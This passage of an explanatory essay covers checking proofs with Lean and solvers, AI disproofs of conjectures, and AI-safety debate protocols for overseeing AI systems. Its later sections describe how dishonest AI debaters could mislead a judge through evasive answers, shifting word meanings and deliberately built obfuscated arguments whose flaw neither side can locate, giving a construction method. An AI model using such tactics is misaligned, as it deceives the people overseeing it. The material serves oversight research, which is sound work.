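for every n from 5 on, with x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375. By this rule, x(14) is always x(13) + 103. The theorem says that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Without the hypothesis about x(13), the conclusion can fail, and a sequence with x(14) = 523 is a counterexample.

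Any counterexample must violate the hypothesis that the researchers removed, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In this example, a counterexample must have x(13) = 420. The researchers use this requirement to give partial credit during training. A model receives a reward of 0.8 for a Lean proof that a counterexample exists and 0.2 for a proof that the removed hypothesis can fail. Partial credit helps on hard problems, where a model that rarely succeeds would otherwise get almost no reward to learn from. Models trained with partial credit solved about 49% of a set of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% for models trained without it.

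A formal target can easily fail to express the intended claim. An earlier draft of the paper asked for a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523, and a model supplied one with x(14) = 0. That sequence meets the draft's target but is not a counterexample, because the theorem's conclusion is true of it. Terry Ding pointed out the error, which Lean would not have caught because the wrong target is a well-formed and true statement.

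The method produced about 575,000 problems from 322,000 theorems. Some of them have no solution, because a hypothesis that one proof uses may not be necessary. Li and colleagues trained two small models, one to propose counterexamples and one to write the Lean proofs, and tested them on three collections:

| Collection | Problems | Solved at first attempt | Best other model | Solved within nine attempts |
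|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 222 | 127 | 302 |
| Faulty Lean translations of correct theorems | 3,000 | 174 | 111 | 313 |
| Reasoning steps from an AI prover | 3,000 | 213 | 144 | 295 |

The improvement over other models is large, but the trained pair still solved only about a tenth of the problems in the last two collections. The researchers acknowledge that the collections contain inaccuracies, so some of the unsolved problems may have no counterexample. Failing to solve a problem doesn't show whether it has one, so the right verdict on the unsolved problems is "inconclusive".

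Most of the gain came from writing better Lean proofs. On the textbook problems, training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised first-attempt success from 14.1% to 15.2%, while training only the model that writes the proofs raised it to 19.1%. The proof-writing model also often did not use the proposed counterexample.

### Checking a model's reasoning about computer programs

Formal checking of single steps works especially well in narrow subjects, where a program can settle most of the statements that come up. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to proofs about computer programs. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and after each pass through it. To prove that a program with a loop works correctly, one usually needs to find a suitable invariant.

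In one example, a loop runs as long as j ≤ m. The counter *j* starts at 1 and increases by 1 on each pass, while a number *a* starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1. The task is to prove that *a* ends up between −m and m. A language model proposed the invariants that *a* lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j ≥ 1. Both are correct, but they aren't enough to prove the result. Asked to explain its proof, the model reasoned that j > m when the loop ends, and then substituted j = m + 1.

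The researchers' tool, LORIS, uses a model to translate each such inference into a short formula, in this case "if j > m, then j = m + 1". An SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic, then tests the formula. This one is invalid because j could be 3 when m is 1. LORIS gave the model the failed inference and the reason it failed, and the model added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1.

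The model's conclusion was true, because the counter does equal m + 1 when this loop ends. The flaw was a missing premise, and the refuted formula showed the model which one to supply. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it proposed that *a* always lies between −m and m. That is the result the model had to prove, and it can't serve as an invariant by itself because it doesn't rule out a pass that starts with *a* = m and ends with *a* = m + 1.

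With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs at least once in five runs, 140 of them only after this kind of feedback. Two earlier tools, which give the model cases where its invariant fails but don't check its reasoning, solved 414 and 409.

A hand check of 108 translated steps found that 90 were faithful. A bad translation is less serious for LORIS than for a grader. Unlike *FaithSieve*, LORIS has a second test, in which a separate verification program checks the final invariant against the code. A bad translation can still send the model a mistaken criticism and waste a round, but it can't lead LORIS to accept a bad proof.

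Checking steps one at a time also has limits. In one program that GPT-4.1 failed to solve, a branch that reverses the sign of a number can never run. The model's reasoning relied on the assumption that it could, and despite feedback on individual inferences, the model kept revising its reasoning about negative values rather than that assumption.

### Separate modules without a formal language

Lean can check a step only if someone has defined the objects it mentions, which nobody has done for much of current research. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* organizes a proof like a formal one but leaves the content in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the dependencies aren't circular. A language model then checks each module separately,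 assuming that the conclusions the module uses are correct.

Translating steps into formal statements can expose a change in a claim that is easy to miss in a long text. In one solution to an olympiad problem, an early result says that a set S can't contain both a nonzero number d and its opposite −d. A later lemma uses this result as though it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. With the result and the lemma in one module, the checker detected the unsupported inference.

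The researchers tested the method on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. It found more of these errors than direct judging did and raised fewer objections that didn't match any of them. But even after eight runs, both methods had missed roughly 40% of the errors. The unmatched objections weren't necessarily wrong, because the authors may not have noticed or disclosed every mistake.

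A smaller test used 16 AI-written research proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. To get credit for an error, a checker had to locate it and correctly explain what was wrong. In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors and direct judging found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of the objections from each were genuine. Another language model decided which objections matched the referees' reports.

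No Lean proof supports any of these objections, so a reader still has to judge them. The researchers accept this limitation in order to cover mathematics that formal libraries can't yet express, and they note that formalizing research can take experts months or years. That estimate is becoming outdated. In August 2026, Claude produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own, according to Anthropic. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and Anthropic had two independent programs check it.

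### Disproofs of famous conjectures

AI systems have recently disproved several well-known conjectures by finding counterexamples. Claude Fable 5 found one to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted it in July 2026. The conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much the function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function can be reversed, so no two inputs have the same output.

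Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. The function takes x, y and z and returns three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, as NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* notes. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader with some calculus can check both facts on paper. Others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The two-variable version of the conjecture is still open.

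The conjecture had also attracted many claimed proofs, including some by Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that critics found subtle errors in each. The counterexample shows that any claimed proof of the full conjecture must contain a mistake, but, like Simpson's counterexample, it doesn't show where a particular argument goes wrong.

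Claude's function can help a critic find a mistake in one of the failed proofs. The critic can check whether each line of the proof is true of the function. The last line, that the function can be reversed, is false. If an earlier line is true and the next, which is supposed to follow from it, is false, then the function is a countermodel to that step. Earlier steps may also be invalid, so this is not necessarily the first mistake.

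Other disproofs need much longer certificates. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns the diameter of shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter is the largest number of edges needed to walk from one corner to another by the shortest route along the edges. For a cube it is 3. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos answered no in 2010 by constructing a shape whose diameter is 1.05 times that limit. The polynomial conjecture is the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d limits the diameter of every such shape.

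No single shape can refute the weaker version, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover it. A refutation needs an infinite family of shapes whose diameters eventually exceed every polynomial limit, and a proof that they do. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published such a proof, found by one of its models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the proof runs to 57 pages and that Lean has checked it. The mathematician Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, places the result among many recent AI-driven ones on questions he had posed or studied. An OpenAI model's earlier disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture also relied on an infinite family of examples. OpenAI says that outside mathematicians checked that proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

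A counterexample that is a single object can also need a long certificate. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a given kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Per Enflo showed in the 1970s that the answer is no for Banach spaces, a broad class of spaces in which vectors have lengths, by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The certificate must contain both the operator and a proof that it has no such subspace. A checker can't confirm this by calculating a few values, because there are infinitely many subspaces to rule out.

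Enflo's operator doesn't answer the narrower question about Hilbert spaces, which are Banach spaces with a richer geometry. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper on that question, and Live Science's *A 79-year-old mathematician may have just solved an infinite dimension puzzle* describes the paper as 13 pages long with a single reference. The operator could still help refute an argument that every operator on a Hilbert space has such a subspace. If the same reasoning applied to all Banach spaces, it would also prove something false, as Blum's method did.

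## How a debate between AI systems narrows a dispute to one checkable step

Many arguments are hard to state in Lean, and some are too long for a judge to read. Debate is a proposal for these cases. Each exchange between the two AI systems shrinks the part in dispute until the judge can check what remains.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters answer the same question, then argue for up to a fixed number of turns. The rules don't assign sides, so both can give the same answer. One debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself. After training, they could use the model's answers without running more debates.

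Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would cover every relevant point, including beaches and the weather, along with every reply to it, every reply to that reply, and so on. Together these form a tree with a huge number of branches, and the debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters always choose their best move, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which of them is better.

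To keep debates short, the rules have to discourage changing the subject. If Alice answered the point about Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she would lose, because Bob had given a good enough reason to prefer his answer over hers. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. In competitive debates between people, a debater loses marks for leaving a point unanswered, so a judge used to that custom might need explicit instructions not to penalize this.

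The paper applies the idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about one small inference, such as this one:

1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
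2. Forgetful functors are unique.
3. Left adjoints are unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

If Alice accepts the first three lines and rejects the fourth, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong. She can't then object to another lemma, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Her defeat shows that her objection was bad, but it supports the proof only to the extent that she could have found a better objection if the proof were flawed.

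Some questions are too hard to settle in the time available, so a debate also needs a verdict like "inconclusive". Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to show who wins from some position in a board game, and Alice says this is too few. They then play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, her admission was justified.

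### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes of problems from the section on formal logic by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. On its own, this algorithm can decide the problems in P. If one debater gives it a certificate, it can decide the problems in NP. If a second debater can reply, it can decide questions of the form "is there a statement by Alice that stands up to every reply by Bob?" Each further turn adds another "is there" or "for every" to the question. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the algorithm can decide the problems in PSPACE, which are those that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

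Deciding whether a propositional argument is valid is a problem in PSPACE, and no known proof system always gives short certificates of validity. In a debate, Alice says that an argument with 300 sentence letters is valid, and Bob must reply with a countermodel, which the judge checks. If the argument is valid, every assignment Bob could name fails the check, and Alice wins without giving a proof. Bob's failure settles the question only because the theorem assumes that he would have found a countermodel if one existed. Without that assumption, a failed search would leave the question open.

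A dispute over a count can be narrowed in a similar way. There are 25 prime numbers below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The count of 15 is right, so Bob disputes the 11. Alice has to split that range, and says there are 6 from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99. Bob disputes the 5, and they continue until Alice must defend a claim about one number, perhaps that 91 is prime. Until then the judge has only added small numbers. Now the judge checks that 91 is 7 times 13. The same method works for ranges far too large for the judge to search.

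Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which the best possible play gives the right answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best move, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every PSPACE problem. They also list ways human judges might fall short. People tend to accept bad arguments for what they already believe, and they may lose track of a debate of 100 statements even if they can follow any three in a row.

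### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

The assumption of unlimited computing power is unrealistic. Honest debaters might be able to win only by searching through every possibility, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore designed debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The debates are "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work.

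Their simplest version is a form of bisection. Suppose a program adds 1,024 payments to a running total that starts at zero, one payment per step. Alice reports a final total that is 10 too high, because at step 700 she added 17 to 4,305 and got 4,332. In each round, Alice states the total at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and Bob says which half is wrong:

| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice states the total after step | Her figure is | Bob disputes the |
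|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | right | second half |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | wrong | first half |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | right | second half |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | wrong | first half |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | right | second half |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | right | second half |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | right | second half |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | wrong | first half |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | right | second half |
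| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | right | second half |

Only step 700 is left. Alice has said that the total was 4,305 before it and 4,332 after it. The judge looks up payment 700, which is 17, and finds that the new total should be 4,322.

This works even if Alice invents new figures as she goes. At the start, the disputed stretch begins with a correct total (zero) and ends with a wrong one. If her midpoint total is right, the second half also begins with a correct total and ends with a wrong one, and if it is wrong, the first half does. Bob picks that half each time, so after ten rounds he has narrowed the dispute to a single step that begins with a correct total and ends with a wrong one. If Alice has been honest throughout, both halves are correct in every round, and Bob loses whichever he picks. Each extra round doubles the number of steps a debate can cover, so 20 rounds are enough for just over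 a million.

Bob answers "first" or "second" ten times, without offering a countermodel or saying which rule Alice broke. His answers still single out a false statement about one step, which is a flaw witness that the judge can confirm. It shows that Alice's account of the computation is incorrect. Her final total could be right anyway, because two mistakes could cancel out, but a debater with the right total could run the program and report the true figures.

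If Alice wins, the judge has confirmed only one of the 1,024 steps. Trusting the rest depends on Bob having been able to pick a half containing a mistake if there was one. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' procedure, he does this by rerunning both halves in every round, for a total of 2,046 steps. If Alice's only mistake is at step 700 and Bob has to guess because he can't rerun the halves, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

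Bisection is useful when the judge can't consult a full record of the computation. If Alice must write out every step in advance and the judge can look up any line, Bob can just name step 700. The paper also includes a version that works this way.

### Steps that need human judgment

A step can be a question for a person as well as a piece of arithmetic. For example, a person might judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. In an example from the same paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI system a plan for reviewing the literature. Alice carries out the plan and leaves out one study, estimating that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes the estimate, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

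Irving and colleagues left open a problem that arises because human answers vary. If each step involves some chance, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but would rarely occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by having Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of their sum determines the outcome. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so neither debater can steer it.

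The number of human judgments then doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, as long as the task is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect on the final answer. Averaging a thousand yes-or-no answers is stable, but determining whether the number of "yes" answers is odd is not, because changing one answer changes the result.

These debates guarantee that an honest debater is more likely to win than a dishonest one, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) points out that they cover a more limited class of problems. The answer must have a justification of reasonable length that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end.

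Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length therefore adds only a fixed number of bits that the judge must read.

*Verde* (2025) applies the same narrowing to a practical dispute between two contractors who report different results for the same machine-learning training run. A referee finds the training step where they diverge, then a single operation within that step. If one contractor used the wrong operation or can't show where an input came from, the referee can decide without computing anything. Otherwise, the referee reruns that one operation.

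### Does every bad argument have a defeater?

Bisection relies on breaking a large claim into smaller ones. AI safety researchers use the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people could answer hard questions this way. Abram Demski doubted that it always works and looked for an argument for using debate that doesn't depend on it. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate someone's values, there is always a way to explain to that person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater.

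An AI system trained only to find defeaters would learn to argue convincingly against anything, including good proposals. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on at every level. In one of his examples, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other system objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second system then concedes.

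For propositional logic, the assumption about bad arguments is a theorem, since every invalid argument has a short countermodel. For ordinary arguments, Demski says only that the hypothesis about values is not clearly true or false, because it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could explain. A commenter objected that the judge must also see that the explanation applies to the argument in question. This is a real difficulty, because a judge may understand why affirming the consequent is a fallacy and still be unsure, as with the raining argument, whether a particular argument commits it.

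Demski also proposed a new scoring rule. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement seems to defeat the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no further points. The loss is larger than the gain to stop a beaten debater from trying one more lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent is sure to refute the lie if the debate continues. If a refuted speaker lost only 1 point, the liar would gain 0.1 points on average (1 minus 0.9). With a loss of 2 points, the liar loses 0.8 on average (1 minus 1.8).

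### The exchange with Shah

In the comments on Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that Demski's assumptions lead back to factored cognition. If every dishonest argument has a defeater and the debaters can find it, someone could build a tree for any correct answer. Each branch would contain the best objection to a claim and the best reply, and a person could check the tree piece by piece.

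Demski replied that this depends on what "dishonest" means. If it covers every argument that lacks such a tree, the assumption is far too strong, because a debater would have to be able to show any flaw in a tree in a single step, however large the tree. Demski compared this to assuming that PSPACE equals NP. Suppose Alice misreports the result of a computation of 2³⁰⁰ steps. Bob may know that the first half is wrong, but the judge has no reason to take his word for it and can confirm it only after 299 more rounds. If every such error could be shown in one step, every wrong answer to a PSPACE problem would have a short certificate showing that it was wrong, and few computer scientists expect that.

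Demski had used "dishonest" more narrowly, for arguments that look good to a person at first but are manipulative. In his example, someone asks an AI system for a short route through many cities and approves any route the system calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking its length. A second system can point out the trick, and the person can then add up the distances. Here debate protects the person judging from a mistake but does not let them answer harder questions than before.

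Debate also doesn't guarantee that every true answer can win. Demski imagined that Plato ate fish for lunch two days before meeting Socrates, and that no evidence of this survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that a debate wouldn't produce this answer, and said the best answer would be that nobody can know.

In another of Demski's examples, one debater ignores the other's argument. The first player says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks this into smaller sums. The second, without responding to those sums, argues that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less than 6. This player can defend "2 + 3 is 6" with another argument of the same kind, and so on without end. If the debate stops before the judge reaches a sum that is obviously false, both players seem to have unfinished arguments. Bisection avoids this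 because Bob has to choose one of Alice's two halves and can't present a rival computation. Shah likewise preferred rules that require each side to respond to the other's claims.

The exchange was most damaging to the scoring rule. Shah asked what would happen if good arguments also had defeaters that convince the judge. In the worst case, every statement has one. The players then can't tell honest statements from dishonest ones by how they fare in the game, so no scoring rule based on the judge's decisions can make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski's rule could even reward a lie. An honest objection earns 1 point but then loses 2 if the opponent convincingly refutes it. If the chance of refutation is above one half, a player does better to concede and let the lie stand.

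Demski conceded that his uneven scoring helps only under strange assumptions, which would make debate look hopeless anyway. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to imply factored cognition after all. They agreed that one could still defend debate by arguing that convincing objections to good arguments exist but are harder to find than objections to bad ones. That claim is about what AI systems learn in training, and Demski thought it would be difficult to become confident of it. He said that spelling out the argument had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate.

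A judge therefore needs to assume both that bad arguments have defeaters and that at least some good arguments survive every objection the debaters can find. When the objections are countermodels, the second assumption holds for every valid argument, because a valid argument has no countermodels. No comparable guarantee is known for objections in ordinary language.

### What should the judge be told to do?

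Demski had raised a separate problem about the judge's instructions. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the list into halves, as Alice did with the primes. Demski considered several instructions and found that none clearly rewards them for doing so:

- *Choose the answer that seems more likely to be true.* Early in training, the debaters' claims are unreliable, so splitting the list gives the judge no reason to believe either side. Late in training, the judge may simply trust whichever debater is usually right, and ignore the arguments.
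- *Accept any statement that nobody has refuted.* This rewards whoever speaks last.
- *Rule against the first debater to say something demonstrably false.* This rewards saying as little as possible. If one debater says that the sum is 92 and stops there, while the other says that it is 91 because the halves add up to 50 and 41, only the second has given the opponent anything to attack.

Christiano answered with a rule that depends on how many rounds remain. When none remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said, giving little weight to claims that are not evident. When rounds remain, the judge assumes that the debater who made an unchallenged statement could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. If the other debater challenges a statement, the two hold that shorter debate, and its result decides the whole dispute.

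Under this rule, the judge will accept 50 and 41 unless someone challenges them, and can add them to get 91. The debater who says 92 must therefore say which figure is wrong and defend that objection in the next round, where the debaters repeat the process with a shorter list.

The rule gives debaters a reason to break their claims down, but it requires the judge to assume that unchallenged claims are defensible, which is often false. At the start of training, many are indefensible and go unchallenged because the opponent hasn't yet learned to attack them. Even at the end, Christiano said, a lack of challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by making one. He considered it an open research question how much a judge can infer from the fact that a claim would survive a debate of a given length.

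### Rules for ordinary language

In a computation, both sides agree on what each statement means. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports that when people debated physics questions in tests, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers responded with a fixed structure in which each debater supports an answer with a set of smaller claims and may object to the opponent's claims. The next round is about one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

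This structure gave dishonest debaters a new opportunity to change the meaning of a word, such as "between", from one round to the next. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent disputes the count of three, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the count of two, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible by itself, but together they count 5 twice.

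The remedy is *cross-examination*. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of it. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which claim the debate has gone on to examine. In the example, the opponent asks whether each range includes its endpoints:

- If both ranges include 5, the two claims are true but don't add up to five primes, so the opponent attacks the addition.
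- If only the lower range includes 5, the upper one contains just one prime, and the second claim is false.
- If only the upper range includes 5, the lower one contains just two primes, and the first claim is false.
- If the copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

In the tests with people, the word whose meaning shifted was often harder to spot than "between". One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, and a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one claim and both the ice and the air in the next. People can't be copied, so the researchers devised a substitute for copying to use with human debaters. If a debater gives an answer the opponent did not expect, they go back to the earlier round, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there.

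In theory, cross-examination also extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

An argument can mislead even when all its premises are true. For example, someone might argue that no pets are mammals because some pets are birds and no birds are mammals. Both premises are true, so an opponent who has to dispute one of them cannot challenge the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano therefore also let debaters dispute, in each round, whether the claims made so far favour one answer over the other. The opponent can then point out that dogs are both pets and mammals.

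Under the revised rules, both debaters also answer the same question, and the judge decides which answer is better instead of whether a claim is true. It is unclear, for instance, whether "the King of France is bald" is false or merely badly put, since France has no king. When the question is whether he is bald, "France has no king" is clearly a better answer than "yes" or "no".

Comparing answers causes trouble when the answers are probabilities. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98 times out of 100. The researchers therefore score debaters on the probability they gave to the actual outcome, using a rule that gives the dishonest debater a small gain in those 98 cases and a large loss in the other two, so that the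 honest answer scores better on average.

Under a smaller rule, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it chooses which claim to examine next. This discourages debaters from stalling by raising the same question repeatedly. None of these rules helps an honest debater who knows that the opponent's conclusion is false but can't tell which claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often put their opponents in that position by using what the two researchers called obfuscated arguments.

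## Debates in which neither side can find the flaw

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. Bisection, the repeated halving described in the previous section, fails on such an argument because Bob doesn't know which half to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions. They had chosen judges who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. New rules had dealt with evasive answers and shifting definitions, but dishonest debaters could still argue effectively by building a tree of plausible claims that led to the wrong answer. At the early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, so the only way to find it seemed to be to check every claim. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone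 could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language.

### How to build an argument with a hidden flaw

A dishonest debater picks a relevant sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is about as likely to be false as true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends each assertion by the same method.

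The method is easiest to follow in logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that nobody knows to be true or false. The debater claims:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

F follows by modus ponens, so the opponent can't attack the inference. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false: claim 1 if A is false, and claim 2 if A is true. Suppose A says that some distant digit of π, which nobody has calculated, is even. Then neither debater knows which claim is false, including the one who made them up. (A real debater would choose something more relevant.)

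To defend claim 1, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and makes two more claims:

- If B, then A.
- If it is true that "if B, then A", then A.

These two claims together imply A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The debater can split each claim in the same way with a third statement, C. If A is false, exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false. An opponent who examined 100 of them at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

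### "One of these steps is wrong, but I can't say which"

An honest opponent who knows that F is false can truthfully say that one of the steps must be wrong. Simpson said much the same about the 1989 proof by Kapranov and Voevodsky. But in a debate, a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a correct argument.

Whether the argument is good or bad, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely, and another who thinks there must be one somewhere. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because almost every step is right even in a bad argument.

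If the judge knew that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one, the judge could tell the cases apart, because the critic's failure would count in the argument's favour. But an honest debater may not know this, or may know it only from experience that is hard to convey. One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the evidence might be only a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach makes things messy and another is cleaner.

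Judges can't distrust every long argument either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments in full, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even then, if 30 claims are independent and each is 99% likely to be true, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are true.

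It isn't suspicious for a debater's argument to differ from the debater's actual reasons. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts that a lay judge doesn't have. To convince the judge, the expert has to build a much longer argument without those concepts, and may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, published as a challenge to find its two prime factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has a prime factor smaller than itself.

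The honest debater can show that RSA-2048 is not prime without finding its factors. If a number p greater than 2 is prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater runs a more sophisticated test on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test is reliable.

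The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but the dishonest debater chooses X so that both debaters think the two claims are equally likely to be false. If the honest debater disputes one of them, the dishonest debater splits that range and makes the same kind of claim about each part. A debater who always knew which range to dispute could find a factor in about a thousand rounds, because the smaller factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴. Finding one would be very hard. RSA-260, a smaller number from the same set of challenges, has 862 binary digits and was factored in 2026. According to figures in *New RSA number factored*, breaking a key with 2,048 binary digits takes about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, times as much work.

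The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof would be far easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat the absence of a known mistake as evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. A reader also asked why the judge couldn't check the whole honest argument, which is a fair objection because textbooks prove such tests reliable in a few pages. The physics arguments are better evidence of a problem because the honest ones were long too, and nobody had found a way to tell them from the dishonest ones.

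The problem of obfuscated arguments greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle questions in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination. If they are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Roughly, this means the argument must be short enough to write out in full. A program trained to imitate a human checker could then read all of it, so there would be little need for a debate. In 2025, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements of its case for safe AI.

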